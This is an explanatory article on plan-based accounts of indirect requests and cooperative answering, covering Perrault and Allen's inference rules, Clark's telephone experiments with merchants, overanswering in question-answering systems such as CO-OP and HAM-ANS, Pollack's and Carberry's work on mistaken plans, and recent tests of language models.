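Perrault and Allen found that their theory, like Gordon and Lakoff's, classified too many utterances as requests. Because "Can you reach the salt?" and "Are you able to reach the salt?" ask the same thing, they have the same surface act, and the rules turn both into requests. But in Perrault and Allen's judgment, only "Can you" normally conveys a request. A speaker who says "Are you able" may well want the salt, but does not want the hearer to recognize this. They concluded that the chain of nested inferences should stop soon after the literal question, but they saw no obvious way to stop it without making the heuristics sensitive to grammar.

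The linguist Jerrold Sadock offered a simpler explanation, that "Can you …?" is an idiom that directly expresses a request. But someone who is asked "Can you pass the salt?" can answer "Yes" and then pass it, which would be odd if the sentence were not also a question.

Perrault and Allen conceded that their rules, which worked on beliefs and wants, could not explain where "please" can appear in a request. Sadock had observed that it can begin any sentence that conveys a request, including "Please, it's cold in here." He thought that it can end a sentence only if the sentence also has the right form, so that "Can you close the window, please?" is fine but "It's cold in here, please" is not. Sadock's rule may be wrong, since Allen and Hinkelman later gave "I need the door opened, please" as an unmistakable request, although it is a statement in form.

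Elizabeth Hinkelman and Allen argued in 1989 that it was a mistake to start from a single literal meaning. If hearers derived every indirect request by general reasoning, the same forms should work in every language. But Searle reported that a literal Czech translation of "Can you open the door?" does not readily work as a request, and that Hebrew speakers commonly make requests by saying what literally means "You want to …" Hinkelman and Allen add anecdotal evidence that children first learn to understand "Can you pass the salt?" as a request and may learn the yes/no reading much later.

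Hinkelman and Allen, in *Two Constraints on Speech Act Ambiguity*, replaced the literal meaning with a set of candidates. Rules of English suggest the candidates, and reasoning about plans removes those that do not fit the situation. For "Can you speak Spanish?" two rules do most of the work:

1. A yes/no question may be a literal question or some other speech act.
2. A question that has "can you" and a verb of action may be a request or some other speech act.

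The program combines each possibility under rule 1 with each under rule 2 and discards contradictory pairs, such as an act that is both a literal question and a request. The three remaining candidates are a literal question, a request, and an unspecified speech act that lets the program look further if necessary. If the speaker adds "please," another rule limits the candidates to attempts to get the hearer to do something, which rules out the literal question. Hinkelman and Allen checked this rule against 43 million words of news stories, which contained several hundred examples of "please."

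The program then tests the candidates with simple versions of the plan heuristics. The literal question has no purpose if both people already know that the hearer speaks Spanish, and the request can't succeed if both know that she doesn't. The same kind of test distinguishes "I quit!" said to a boss from "I quit!" said to a friend, because a person can resign only to her employer. The program needs full plan inference, with its long searches, only if no candidate passes or if the remaining ambiguity matters.

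This approach separates the sentences that Perrault and Allen could not. A request is among the initial candidate interpretations of "Can you lift that rock?" but not of "Are you able to lift that rock?", where the program has to work out a request by plan inference if the literal question makes no sense. Allen and Hinkelman also wanted to rule out "Tell me whether you are able to lift that rock" as a request to lift the rock. It is less clear that they succeeded, because their rule for imperatives allows roughly any attempt to get the hearer to act, including a request to lift the rock.

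The linguistic rules did not include how likely each candidate interpretation was. Any "can you" sentence was treated equally as a request and as a question about ability, though Allen and Hinkelman thought that "Can you open the door?" was much more likely to be a request. They suggested adding weights but were not sure how to set them, since people also ask questions about ability, such as "Can you eat three pizzas in ten minutes?"

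### What merchants said on the telephone

Perrault and Allen relied on their own intuitions about English, while the psychologist Herbert Clark tested how people respond to such sentences. In the five experiments reported in *Responding to Indirect Speech Acts* (Clark, 1979), a caller telephoned 950 merchants in the San Francisco area, asked each for one ordinary piece of information, and wrote down the reply. A merchant could answer the literal question ("Yes, we do"), give the information ("Six o'clock"), or do both. Clark took an answer to the literal question as a sign that the merchant thought the caller might have meant the question seriously.

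In one experiment, the caller asked shops when they closed, with 30 shops for each wording. In another, she asked bank clerks about the interest on a savings account, with 50 clerks for each wording. The percentages leave out a few replies that fitted no category.

| Wording | Literal answer only | Both | Information only |
|---|---|---|---|
| What time do you close tonight? | 0 | 0 | 97 |
| Could you tell me what time you close tonight? | 0 | 0 | 97 |
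| Would you mind telling me what time you close tonight? | 0 | 23 | 70 |
| Do you close before seven tonight? | 13 | 57 | 27 |
| Can you please tell me what the interest is …? | 0 | 8 | 92 |
| Can you tell me what the interest is …? | 0 | 16 | 84 |
| Are you able to tell me what the interest is …? | 4 | 30 | 64 |

The bank results confirm that wording matters, but not quite in the way that Perrault and Allen or Hinkelman and Allen described. Clerks were about twice as likely to say "yes" to "Are you able" as to "Can you," so they took the literal question more seriously. Yet 94% of those who heard "Are you able" still gave the interest rate. On a call to a bank, the caller's purpose is obvious enough that an unusual phrasing hardly hides it. (The effect of "please" was too small for the experiment to establish.)

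The replies do not show whether the merchants heard an indirect request or just wanted to be helpful, which is the difference between the two derivations of "Do you know the secret?" Clark thought the merchants themselves were often unsure whether the caller had made a request. By giving the information, they could satisfy a request if there was one and be helpful if there was not.

When asked a "Would you mind" question, seven merchants answered it literally, and six of them said "yes" or something like it, which taken literally means that they *would* mind. Clark prefers the explanation that they treated the question as "Will you tell me?" and answered that.

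Two other experiments kept the form of the sentence almost constant and varied the caller's apparent plan. In one, the caller asked 100 liquor stores, "Does a fifth of Jim Beam cost more than $5?" When she began with "I want to buy some bourbon," half of the merchants answered the literal question. When she began with "I've got $5 to spend," two-thirds did. In the other experiment, she asked restaurants about credit cards. When she asked, "Do you accept Master Charge cards?" only two of the 32 restaurants that accepted Master Charge went on to name other cards. When she asked, "Do you accept credit cards?" just over half of the restaurants that took at least one card said which ones. When she asked, "Do you accept any kinds of credit cards?" about nine in ten did.

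Clark explained the difference by what the merchants could infer about the caller. Someone who mentions only Master Charge probably has that card and needs only a yes or no. Someone who asks about "any kinds" probably has several cards, but not all of them, and needs to know which ones the restaurant takes. These are clear cases of plan inference, since all the questions have the form "Do you accept …?"

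A hearer can also use evidence outside the sentence. Kelly, Barr and colleagues found that people were more likely to recognize an indirect request when a relevant pointing gesture accompanied the words than when they had either alone.

### Does the hearer work through the question first?

The derivations start with the literal question and end with the request, but people may not think in that order. Clark and Peter Lucy had earlier proposed that a hearer works out the literal meaning first and looks for an indirect one only if the literal meaning does not fit. By 1979, Clark considered this model misleading and thought that hearers work out both meanings together, using the wording, the situation and the speaker's likely plan as each becomes available. A taxi driver who hears a new passenger say "Grand Central Station" can guess the request from those three words, but has to use the rest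 of the sentence to check that the passenger isn't asking where the station is.

Timing results support the later view. Clark cites a study by Schweller in which people understood conventional forms faster as requests than as literal questions, but understood unconventional forms faster in their literal meaning. Hinkelman and Allen cite a similar finding by Raymond Gibbs and conclude that a psychologically plausible model can't derive idiomatic meanings from literal ones. Perrault and Allen did not intend their derivations to describe what happens in a hearer's head, and they expected any efficient program to skip many of the steps. So the timing results count against using the full chain as a model of everyday understanding, but not against using it to explain why a question can serve as a request.

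To explain why some forms became conventional and others did not, Gibbs proposed that forms such as "Can you …?" and "Will you …?" are conventional to the extent that they name the greatest potential obstacle to the hearer's compliance. Francik and Clark (1985), in *How to Make Requests That Overcome Obstacles to Compliance*, also connected the form of a request with what might keep the hearer from complying. A speaker who doubts that a stranger knows the time has a reason to ask "Do you know what time it is?" instead of "What time is it?" This idea fits the plan-based theory well, because ability, willingness and knowledge are all preconditions of doing what the speaker wants.

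Plans do not fully explain the choice, however. Hinkelman and Allen point out that "Got a light?" and "Got a dime?" are ordinary requests while "Got a donut?" is an odd one, although each asks about the same precondition. In *Natural Conventions and Indirect Speech Acts*, Simons and Zollman (2019) develop the idea of a "natural convention" for English indirect requests and argue that the question of whether such requests are conventional needs a more nuanced answer than yes or no.

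## When should an answer say more than the question asked?

The merchants who told Clark's caller more than she literally asked for may have heard an indirect request. But a railway clerk who is asked "When does the next train to Montreal leave?" might reply "At 6:15 at Gate 7," adding the gate although the passenger asked only for the time. Perrault and colleagues used this exchange to argue that hearers would need plan inference even if everyone always spoke literally.

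In Allen and Perrault's account, the clerk infers what the passenger is trying to do, looks for anything likely to prevent it, and gives an answer that removes the difficulty. They called these difficulties obstacles, and defined them as goals in the speaker's plan that the speaker cannot easily achieve without help. In a critical survey of question-answering systems in *Planning Responses From High-Level Goals*, Cheikes (1992) points out that the idea also explains behavior outside conversation, such as opening a door for someone whose arms are full. Allen's clerk program dealt with only one kind of obstacle, a lack of knowledge.

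### From the departure time to the gate

The program assumed that anyone who came to the information booth wanted either to board a departing train or to meet an arriving one. According to Cheikes (1989), in *The Architecture of a Cooperative Respondent*, it searched for the passenger's plan by reasoning forward from the passenger's words with the inference rules and backward from each expected goal with the planning rules. It rated a candidate plan higher if the plan's forward and backward parts mentioned matching objects or met at the same action or goal, or if a description in the plan fitted exactly one thing.

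For the Montreal question, the reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. The passenger makes a surface request that the clerk say when the next train to Montreal leaves.
2. The effect of being told is knowing, so the passenger wants to know the departure time.
3. People need the departure time to board a train, so the passenger may want to board this one.
4. Boarding is one of the two expected goals. The other is meeting a train, which doesn't fit a question about a train leaving for Montreal.
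5. To board, the passenger must know the time and the gate. The question shows that she doesn't know the time, and nothing suggests that she knows the gate.
6. The clerk knows both, and says "At 6:15 at Gate 7."

If a passenger doesn't know the departure time, Allen called this an explicit obstacle, because her question reveals it. If she doesn't know the gate, he called this an implicit obstacle, because the clerk can find it only by examining her plan. If the last train has gone, the clerk can instead reply "There won't be one until tomorrow," which tells her what she most needs to know without giving a departure time.

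The same method works for questions that are not full sentences. "The 3:15 train to Windsor?" has no verb and doesn't specify what the passenger wants to know. The program starts with a request about a train to Windsor that either arrives or departs at 3:15, and leaves blanks in the logical formula to fill in as it infers the plan. It does not have to reconstruct the missing words. The station is in Toronto, so a train to Windsor must be departing, and the passenger must want to board it. She already knows the time but probably not the gate, so the clerk answers "Gate 8."

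Both passengers need a time and a gate to board a train. The clerk leaves the time out of the second answer because the second passenger has just mentioned it. The wording of a question is therefore evidence about what the speaker knows as well as what she wants. But it may not be enough to identify her plan. "When is the Windsor train?" could be about a train to Windsor or from it, so the clerk has to ask which.

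A speaker may also intend the hearer to notice an obstacle. If a passenger asks "Do you know when the Windsor train leaves?" as a literal question, "Yes, at 3:15" removes two obstacles, because she knew neither the time nor whether the clerk knew it. If she asks it as an indirect request, the only obstacle is that she doesn't know the time, and she intends the clerk to recognize this. When the clerk notices that a passenger needs the gate for the Montreal train, and the passenger didn't intend the clerk to notice, giving the gate is help and not part of answering a request.

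### When a correct answer misleads

A driver asks "Where's the nearest service station?" The nearest one is two blocks east, but it is closed. Perrault and colleagues judge that "Two blocks east" would be misleading on its own, although it is a true and complete answer. They consider "It's closed" a suitable reply and think adding "Two blocks east" would be unnecessary.

The literal answer misleads because people expect a cooperative hearer to check their plans for obstacles. The driver will assume that if the station were closed, the other person would have said so. The purpose is even plainer in Cheikes's version, where the person asking is on foot and carrying an empty gasoline can. That person wants gasoline, so directions to a closed station would clearly be unhelpful.

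The example also shows that considering the driver's plan can make an answer shorter, since the location no longer matters if the driver can't use the station. But Perrault and colleagues are right that the location is unnecessary only if they have inferred the right plan. A driver who planned to meet a friend outside the station would still need to know where it was. Someone who replies only "It's closed" withholds the requested information based on a guess about the driver's plan.

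### Why stop at the gate?

A passenger going to Montreal also needs a ticket, money to pay for it, and enough time to walk to the gate. She may need to know where the stairs are or whether she can take her bicycle. Any of these conditions of her plan might not be met, but a clerk who went through all of them could delay her so long that she missed the train.

Overanswering means giving more information than the question literally asked for, so even telling her the gate counts. The difficulty is knowing which extra information she would welcome. Cheikes objects that the obstacle principle gives little guidance on this. Plans can in principle be broken down into ever smaller steps, and the principle does not specify how far a helpful person should look for trouble. The answer depends mostly on how one interprets the word "easily" in the definition of an obstacle.

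Whether an answer should say more depends partly on what the person already knows. A passenger who mentions the 3:15 train shows they already know its time, but often the clerk has to rely on what most passengers know, much as the restaurant staff in Clark's study had to guess which credit cards a caller had.

What the hearer knows also affects how to phrase an answer. Perrault and colleagues suggest that "In the drawer with the hammer" is a good answer to "Where's the screwdriver?" if the hearer knows where the hammer is. Otherwise, "In the third drawer from the left" may be better. An extra detail can be useless if the hearer can't connect it with anything familiar.

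How much an answer should say also depends on whose job it is to deal with the problem. Cheikes argues that a clerk at an information booth needn't treat a missing ticket as an obstacle, because both people understand that the clerk isn't responsible for providing one. But if the passenger doesn't know where tickets are sold, the clerk may need to tell them. To make this distinction, a program would need information about both the clerk's role and the passenger's plan.

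People may also prefer to do something themselves, as the customer at the steak counter might. The clerk could then infer the plan correctly and still offer unwelcome help. The rules for finding obstacles don't settle whether to take over a step that someone is able and willing to do.

These problems hardly arise in the station program because it has two possible goals and a few facts about trains, so there isn't much it could add. Perrault and colleagues acknowledged that the setting was limited and that their model did not track what people were paying attention to. They expected it would be hard to extend the model beyond exchanges of a few utterances until they better understood how people change topics and goals.

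Perrault and colleagues also described a case that calls for more flexibility than their rules allowed. A secretary tells a shady businessman that the tax authorities are on the phone, and he replies, "I'm not here." The reply is literally false and close to nonsense, but the secretary knows what to do. They did not know how tolerant a program would have to be to work this out, or whether it should treat the phrase as an idiom.

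### Correcting what the question takes for granted

Database systems of the same period usually had no model of what users were trying to do. Some of their designers used the question itself to decide what extra information to give. Jerrold Kaplan's CO-OP system, which Cheikes describes, looked for false assumptions in the question.

Suppose someone asks "Did Donald divorce Marla?" and the two were never married. "No" is true, but it seems to confirm that they were married. Kaplan called this kind of assumption a presumption. If a presumption is false, the question has at most one correct direct answer. People who ask a question normally believe that more than one answer is possible, so asking it is evidence that they hold the assumption. Kaplan proposed that a cooperative respondent who notices a false presumption should at least point it out.

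CO-OP applied this rule when a search found nothing. In one of Cheikes's examples, a user asks which programmers from the Windows group are in department 67. If that department has no programmers at all, a user told "None" could still think it has programmers from other groups. The better answer is "I don't know of any programmers in department 67."

When a question's assumptions were sound but the search found nothing, CO-OP could drop a restriction and offer the results of the wider search. A user who asked about oceanography projects sponsored by NASA headquarters would learn that there were none and get a list of the other projects it sponsored. This is riskier than correcting a false assumption, which is needed whatever the user's purpose, because a list of other projects is useful only to someone who cares more about the sponsor than about oceanography.

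Amihai Motro used this kind of widening to test the assumptions behind a question. If nobody matches "Which female programmers are assigned to the Frobozz project?", the system drops the word "female" and searches again. If there are still no results, the user was probably wrong to think that the project had any programmers, and the system should correct that belief. If every slightly wider search succeeds, the original question was reasonable and its answer is "none." The system can then offer the wider results as a partial answer.

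Eric Mays developed a way for a system to offer to provide information later. When a user asks whether the U.S.S. Scorpion is within 50 miles of Portsmouth, the system can reply "No, but would you like me to let you know when it is?" The user has only one short sentence to read and can decline the offer if they don't care. Mays's system also used a logic of change over time to avoid offering to report events that could never happen.

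### Adding only what prevents a mistake

In 1984, Aravind Joshi, Bonnie Webber and Ralph Weischedel developed a stricter principle for adding information. An answer should be true and should not lead the user to a false conclusion. If the system can foresee that its answer will mislead the user, it should add whatever is needed to block the false conclusion.

In an example from Annie Gal's question-answering system for a university database, also described by Cheikes, a user asks "Which graduate courses are taught by professors?" and the answer is all of them. A complete list would be accurate, but the user might infer that the university has other graduate courses that professors don't teach. The reply "All graduate courses are taught by professors" prevents this mistake and is shorter.

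This principle and the obstacle principle both give a reason to mention that the service station is closed, because a driver who hears only "Two blocks east" will think it is open. They differ about the Montreal train. A passenger who hears only "At 6:15" hasn't been led to believe anything false about the gate, so the stricter principle gives no reason to mention it. But if the train has moved from its usual gate and the clerk knows that the passenger always takes that train, silence could mislead her, and the clerk would have a reason to mention the gate under either principle.

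Adding information only to prevent false conclusions limits overanswering but leaves out some information that people would welcome. The system still has to reason about the user, since it must predict what she would conclude from the shorter answer.

### Reporting what the search has found

HAM-ANS, a German-language dialogue system built at the University of Hamburg, could answer questions about a street scene. The user was on the telephone and knew the intersection but couldn't see it. In *Case Role Filling as a Side Effect of Visual Search*, Marburger and Wahlster wanted the system to volunteer useful details without knowing specifically why the user was asking.

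Marburger and Wahlster started from the grammar of verbs. A verb such as "travel" can come with a destination, a companion and a means of transport. They think "Yes, to Sicily" is normally a better answer to "Are you going to travel this summer?" than "Yes, by plane" or "Yes, with an old school friend." The system can add any of these details that the question leaves out, but it still has to choose among them.

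Their rule was to report the details the system needed to check whether the event had happened. To establish that a bus turned off, for instance, the system must find which street the bus left and which it entered, so it answers "Did the bus turn off?" with "Yes, from Hartungstreet onto Schlueterstreet." It doesn't have to find out whether a taxi turned at the same time, so it doesn't mention one. To establish that a vehicle stopped, it needs the place but not the reason.

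In a recorded dialogue, a user asked HAM-ANS, "Did a station wagon drive off?" and it replied, "Yes, one on Schlueterstreet." When the user asked whether the green station wagon had stopped on Schlueterstreet, it replied only "Yes." The second question already included the location, so HAM-ANS did not need to add it.

Marburger and Wahlster argue that the rule matches what callers expect, because callers know the system will have to find these details anyway and so don't bother to ask for them. This is plausible for street scenes, but the rule is only indirectly related to the caller's purpose. An insurance investigator might care much more about why a bus stopped than about the street. The rule selects details that are already available, which works well only if callers usually want the same details the program needs.

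The rule also doesn't limit the length of an answer. Wahlster, Marburger and colleagues (1983), in *Over-Answering Yes-No Questions*, therefore designed HAM-ANS to balance informativeness against simplicity when it anticipated obvious follow-up questions. Cheikes summarizes the trade-off in three rules: don't make an answer more complex unless it becomes more informative, don't exceed a fixed maximum complexity, and give as much information as possible within these limits. Cheikes objects that the rules don't determine the maximum. A sensible limit would probably vary with the question, and it was not clear how to calculate one.

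In another application, HAM-ANS played a hotel manager trying to persuade a caller to book a room. It inferred the caller's wishes from indirect remarks and chose descriptions that made the room sound attractive. Volunteering relevant details can therefore serve the answerer's interests as well as the questioner's.

### Choosing among several useful extras

Each of these systems added information for its own reason, but several reasons may apply to one real question. Cheikes and Webber (1989), in *Elements of a Computational Model of Cooperative Response Generation*, proposed that a system first list everything it might usefully convey, then rate the options and choose among them. Their examples came from email between Unix users and consultants at the University of California, Berkeley.

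One user asked whether there was a network link to a computer called ucb-euler, and added that he wanted to send mail there. The consultant gave him the command for sending the mail and explained that messages had to go through another machine, rather than confirming that there was a link, saying how many there were, or describing their speed. The consultant left out "yes" because the instructions made it obvious that a link existed.

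Cheikes and Webber suggest three reasons for dropping an option: another part of the answer makes it unnecessary, something else is more important, or the reply would become too long. These tests are reasonable, but they don't settle how to compare importance. To judge that a command matters more than the number of links, a system still has to know that the user wants to send mail, which he had said in this case.

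Adding one detail can also create a need for another. In reply to a similar question, a consultant told the user to write to "serge@cory" if he had further trouble, then explained that this person was the system manager for the computer. The user hadn't asked who managed it, and the explanation was useful only because the consultant had mentioned the address. Cheikes and Webber think a system should review its planned answer for statements that need explaining before it replies, a step they call reflection. A system that does this must consider the added explanation when it decides whether to include the original detail.

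By 1992, Cheikes was skeptical of the whole approach because researchers had identified helpful-looking patterns and written programs to reproduce them, but had seldom asked why a respondent would want to help in that way. A database's restricted subject matter limited the answers, and a general theory would have to explain those limits. Cheikes proposed starting from the respondent's own goals and offered an architecture as a first approximation.

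### What people add to yes and no

In transcribed conversations, people often say more than "yes" or "no," but this depends on why the question was asked. In *Can You Predict Responses to Yes/no Questions?*, Hockey, Rossen-Knill and colleagues studied eight conversations in which one speaker of Glaswegian English described a route on a map so that another could draw it. They divided the questions into three types: checks that the partner was following or ready to continue, requests to confirm something the speaker already had reason to believe, and ordinary yes/no questions.

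| Type of question | Meaning of answer | Number of answers | "Yes" or "no" alone | "Yes" or "no" with more | Other words only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking that the partner is following | Yes | 40 | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| Asking for confirmation | Yes | 57 | 37% | 44% | 19% |
| Asking for confirmation | No | 8 | 0% | 88% | 13% |
| Other yes/no question | Yes | 40 | 35% | 35% | 30% |
| Other yes/no question | No | 22 | 50% | 27% | 23% |

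The table leaves out 22 answers that committed to neither "yes" nor "no." In the third row, where the speaker expected "yes" and the answer was "no," the partner always said something more. Hockey and colleagues think that people feel obliged to explain an unexpected "no." This fits Kaplan's view that a respondent should correct a false assumption, but the evidence is only eight answers.

The other extra words are not all helpful in the same way. One speaker, asked about a white mountain, replied that she had one to her north, which could help her partner draw the route. But an answer without "yes" or "no" may just give the requested information in another way. The counts measure how often people go beyond a single word, not how often they infer a plan and remove an obstacle.

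### Do people choose what is relevant to the purpose?

Tsvilodub, Franke and colleagues (2023) tested this more directly in *Overinformative Question Answering by Humans and Machines*. In one scenario, the participant works in a café that has only iced coffee, soda and Chardonnay, and a customer asks, "Do you have iced tea?" A plain "no" is correct, but if the participant wants to help the customer find a drink, iced coffee is probably the best one to suggest.

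In the first experiment, 158 people (after exclusions) each typed replies to four of 30 such scenarios, with instructions to be helpful. They most often mentioned only the best alternative. They were less likely to mention the other similar option, list everything available, or offer nothing. They seldom suggested only the unrelated option, such as the wine in the café example.

This doesn't prove that they were thinking about the customer's purpose, because iced coffee is also the item most like iced tea. The second experiment separated the two explanations with 12 scenarios, each in two versions that had the same available items but different purposes. In an invented example, a person who asks for a blanket might want to keep warm, in which case a coat would help, or to protect a vase in a moving van, in which case bubble wrap would.

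The 119 people included in this experiment changed their suggestions according to the questioner's purpose. This is good evidence that they used that purpose to choose what to add, rather than just naming the most similar item. The experiment is weaker evidence about how often people overanswer in ordinary life, because the instructions asked for helpful replies and the scenarios supplied a short list of things to offer.

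Tsvilodub and colleagues gave the same scenarios to several language models, including GPT-3. They prompted GPT-3 either with no example or with one worked example that included an explanation of which alternative was relevant, a suitable answer, or both. The table gives the percentage of replies of each type in the second experiment.

| Reply | People | GPT-3, no example | Explanation only | Answer only | Explanation and answer |
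|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best option for the purpose | 33 | 6 | 28 | 54 | 45 |
| Item most similar to the request | 10 | 9 | 4 | 18 | 14 |
| Another related item, or a mixture | 33 | 31 | 21 | 15 | 22 |
| Unrelated item | 0 | 0 | 3 | 8 | 5 |
| Everything available | 3 | 42 | 39 | 0 | 9 |
| Something else | 13 | 12 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| No alternative | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without an example, GPT-3 listed everything in 42% of its replies, compared with 3% for people, even though the researchers had made the task easier by always putting the best option first. Explaining the reasoning reduced the share of full lists only to 39%. An example answer eliminated full lists, but GPT-3 then suggested an unrelated item 8% of the time. Its replies were closest to people's when it was given both the explanation and the example answer.

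The difference between the two partial examples suggests that GPT-3's long lists were not just a failure to recognize the purpose. With the explanation alone, it chose the best option far more often than before, but it still listed everything in many other replies. To avoid this, it needed an example answer that mentioned only one item. GPT-3 is several generations behind the assistants of 2026, so these percentages are not estimates of how often current systems say too much.

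## What happens when the user's plan is mistaken or the system infers the wrong one?

Allen's station program used a single set of operators both as its knowledge of trains and as its model of what passengers believed. It could therefore represent a passenger who lacked a fact, such as a train's gate, but not one who was wrong about what an action requires or achieves.

In *A Model of Plan Inference*, Pollack (1986) found that Allen's precondition-action rule assumes the speaker and hearer have the same beliefs about actions. Under this rule, a hearer who thinks the speaker wants some condition to hold can infer that the speaker wants to do an action that requires it. The rule does not specify who believes that the action requires the condition. The speaker may have no such plan if only the hearer believes this, and if only the speaker does, the hearer needs some way to find out. Allen's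 program could ignore the difference because it treated the two sets of beliefs as identical. Pollack argued that such a program has no principled way to answer people whose plans won't work.

### A plan as a state of mind

For a planning program such as STRIPS, a plan is a structure of actions that leads to a goal. Following the philosopher Michael Bratman, Pollack distinguished such a structure from the state of mind of someone who has a plan. Later work on joint plans calls a known way of doing something a recipe. Suppose a man intends to find out how Kathy is feeling by phoning the hospital and asking for her room. If Kathy has already gone home, he still has a plan, even though it will fail.

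Pollack analyzed having a plan to do something as three beliefs and three matching intentions:

| The agent believes that … | The agent intends … |
|---|---|
| they can do each act in the plan | to do each act |
| doing these acts will achieve the goal | to do them as a way of achieving the goal |
| each act plays a role in the plan | each act to play that role |

One act in a plan can *generate* another or *enable* it. In the mail program Pollack used as an example, typing "DEL ." generates the act of deleting the current message, because the user has nothing more to do. Typing "HEADER 15" makes message 15 the current one, which enables the user to delete it, but the user still has to type "DEL ." to do so. Pollack worked out the theory only for simple plans, in which each act generates the next.

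In symbols, an agent G has a simple plan consisting of acts a₁, a₂ and so on, ending with the goal, if these four conditions hold (leaving out the times):

- B(G, EXEC(aᵢ)): G believes that each act is possible.
- B(G, GEN(aᵢ, aᵢ₊₁)): G believes that each act generates the next.
- INT(G, aᵢ): G intends each act.
- INT(G, by(aᵢ, aᵢ₊₁)): G intends to do each act in order to do the next.

The plan is invalid if any belief in the first two lines is false. A hearer can judge this only by her own beliefs, and Pollack assumed that she takes those to be complete and correct.

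### Keeping Tom out of the mail file

Pollack's main example is a question to a computer consultant. A user wants to stop Tom from reading his mail file, and asks how to set its permissions so that only faculty members can read it. The user believes that he can set the permissions this way, that he can keep Tom out, and that the first will accomplish the second. The right reply depends on which of these beliefs the consultant shares:

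| What the consultant believes | What she should tell the user |
|---|---|
| The plan will work | The command for setting the permissions |
| He can't set these permissions, but can keep Tom out another way | That the setting is impossible, and that moving the file to a password-protected subdirectory will work |
| He can't set these permissions or keep Tom out at all | That both are impossible |
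| He can set these permissions, but they won't stop Tom | The command, with a warning that it won't keep Tom out, and why |
| He can't set these permissions, and they wouldn't stop Tom anyway | Both facts |

Pollack calls an act unexecutable if it is impossible, and a plan ill-formed if its acts don't fit together as the user expects. The consultant must answer three yes-or-no questions: whether the user can set the permissions, whether doing so keeps Tom out, and whether the user can keep Tom out. Only seven of the eight combinations of answers are possible, because a yes to the first two implies a yes to the third.

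The fourth reply requires the most inference, because the consultant has to work out why the user is wrong. Suppose she knows that restricting a file to a group keeps a person out on two conditions: the person is not in the group, and the person is not the system manager. Tom is the system manager. She can explain the user's mistake in two ways:

1. She can assume that he knows the same rule as she does. He must then think that Tom meets both conditions, so he doesn't know Tom's job. She should say, "that won't keep Tom out: he's the system manager."
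2. She can assume that he knows a version of the rule with one condition missing. He may know perfectly well that Tom is the system manager, but think that only membership of the group matters. She should tell him that file permissions don't apply to the system manager.

If he might be missing both facts, she should give both. Pollack implemented the theory in a small program, SPIRIT, which had a rule for each kind of explanation.

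Sometimes the consultant can't explain the asker's plan. If someone asks how to stand on his head because he wants to talk to Kathy, the intended plan is clear, but a reasonable reply is "Huh?" Pollack calls such a question incoherent. The question about the mail file would also be incoherent if both people knew that Tom was on the faculty, since the new permissions would then let him read it. Pollack therefore requires the hearer to infer both the plan and the beliefs that explain it.

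SPIRIT could answer only a few key examples. It also could not determine which facts were relevant, so it always gave the fullest answer it could, which brought back the problem of overanswering.

Programmers now call a similar situation an XY problem. Someone wants Y, wrongly decides that X is the way to get it, and asks how to do X. *XYBench* (2026) tests language models on such questions. Most come from programming forums, and others were made by inserting likely mistakes into how-to guides. It distinguishes a solution to the stated request, a solution to the intended one, and an explanation of the misconception. Pollack's sample replies contain the same three elements. *XYEval* (2026) argues that an agent that faithfully carries out X has failed to communicate, because it received the words correctly but missed the goal.

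### When the mistake is the system's

*Repairing conversational misunderstandings and non-understandings* (Hirst, McRoy and colleagues, 1994) gives an example in which the questioner's plan is sound but the other person infers the wrong one. She asks where the course CSC104 meets. The other person names the building and room and adds that the class is full, apparently assuming that she wants to take it, and she replies that she teaches it.

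Here the respondent inferred a plan that the questioner did not have. The extra information was useless to her, but it revealed the wrong inference and gave her a chance to correct it. If the respondent had given only the room, neither would have noticed the mistake. That would have done no harm in this case, but the respondent would have kept treating a teacher as a student for the rest of the conversation.

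Sandra Carberry focused mainly on this kind of error. In *User Models* (1986), she objected that Pollack's approach assumes the system has understood the user's plan correctly up to the puzzling question. The question might instead show that the system was already wrong, that the user has moved to another part of the task, or that the user knows something the system doesn't.

Carberry distinguished four ways the system's model can differ from the user's plan. The model may contain errors, be more specific than the user intends, be less specific, or omit something because the system's knowledge is limited. An unfinished model doesn't count as differing from the plan if the user would accept what it contains so far.

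She also proposed a four-phase procedure, based on transcripts of people seeking advice. The system detects a disparity, forms a hypothesis about the cause, responds (often by discussing the problem with the user), and corrects its model. It can detect a disparity when the user sounds surprised or confused, asks something that seems irrelevant to the task, or changes the subject abruptly.

To find the cause, the system has to record the reason for each part of its model. Suppose a student asks an advice system which course satisfies the foreign language requirement in French. Only Bachelor of Arts degrees have this requirement, so the system infers that the student is taking one. The student then asks how many credits of senior project are required, and only Bachelor of Science degrees require a senior project. The student may be confused about the rules, but the system should also consider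 that its own inference may be wrong, because the student never mentioned an arts degree.

Carberry ranked the parts of a model by how much the system should rely on them. The most reliable are what the user said or clearly meant the system to recognize, followed by what the system inferred from its own knowledge of the subject. Default assumptions and guesses about the current topic are the least reliable. Intended recognition is therefore safer than keyhole recognition.

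A call to a radio show about investments illustrates the danger of default assumptions. A retired government employee who was still working wanted to open an individual retirement account (IRA). The adviser told him that he could have had one for the previous year, which surprised the caller because he thought IRAs had only just started. The adviser explained that they had been available to anyone without an existing pension, and the caller replied that his company had a pension. The adviser had assumed that he had none, and now told him that he was not eligible for that year.

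The adviser couldn't tell from the caller's surprise which assumption was wrong. The adviser found the error by stating the assumption so the caller could reject it. Carberry recommends this approach for any part of the model that the system identifies as possibly wrong.

Her last example concerns a system that knows less than the user. The user needs a program called Kermit to transfer files, and the system has said that the computing center will copy it onto a floppy disk. The user then asks how late the university bookstore is open. The system doesn't know where to buy disks, but it knows the bookstore sells textbooks and other educational supplies, so it can guess that the user expects to find disks there too.

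In Carberry's suggested reply, the system gives the closing time, says that it doesn't know whether the store sells disks, and adds that the store is perhaps a good place to try. If the system gave only the closing time, the user might think it knew the store sold them. The system should also record this step in its model as the user's idea, which its own knowledge neither confirms nor contradicts. Carberry proposed this procedure but did not report testing it with users.

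### What the next remark reveals

Hirst and colleagues divide failures of understanding by whether the hearer knows that something is wrong. In *non-understanding*, the hearer finds no interpretation, or finds several and can't choose, so the problem is obvious at once. In *misunderstanding*, the hearer finds one interpretation and believes it, but the speaker intended another. Neither of them notices at first, and they may continue to talk at cross-purposes. Pollack's user instead has a misconception, a false belief that he held before the conversation began.

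People usually resolve non-understanding by working on the description together. In one recorded conversation, someone asks, "What's that weird creature over there?" The other person asks whether she means the one in the corner, which is only a fern. She says she means the one to the left, and learns it is the television aerial. Hirst's group wrote a program that treats a description as a plan for getting the hearer to identify something. The hearer can accept the plan, reject part of it or ask for more detail, and either person can then change it.

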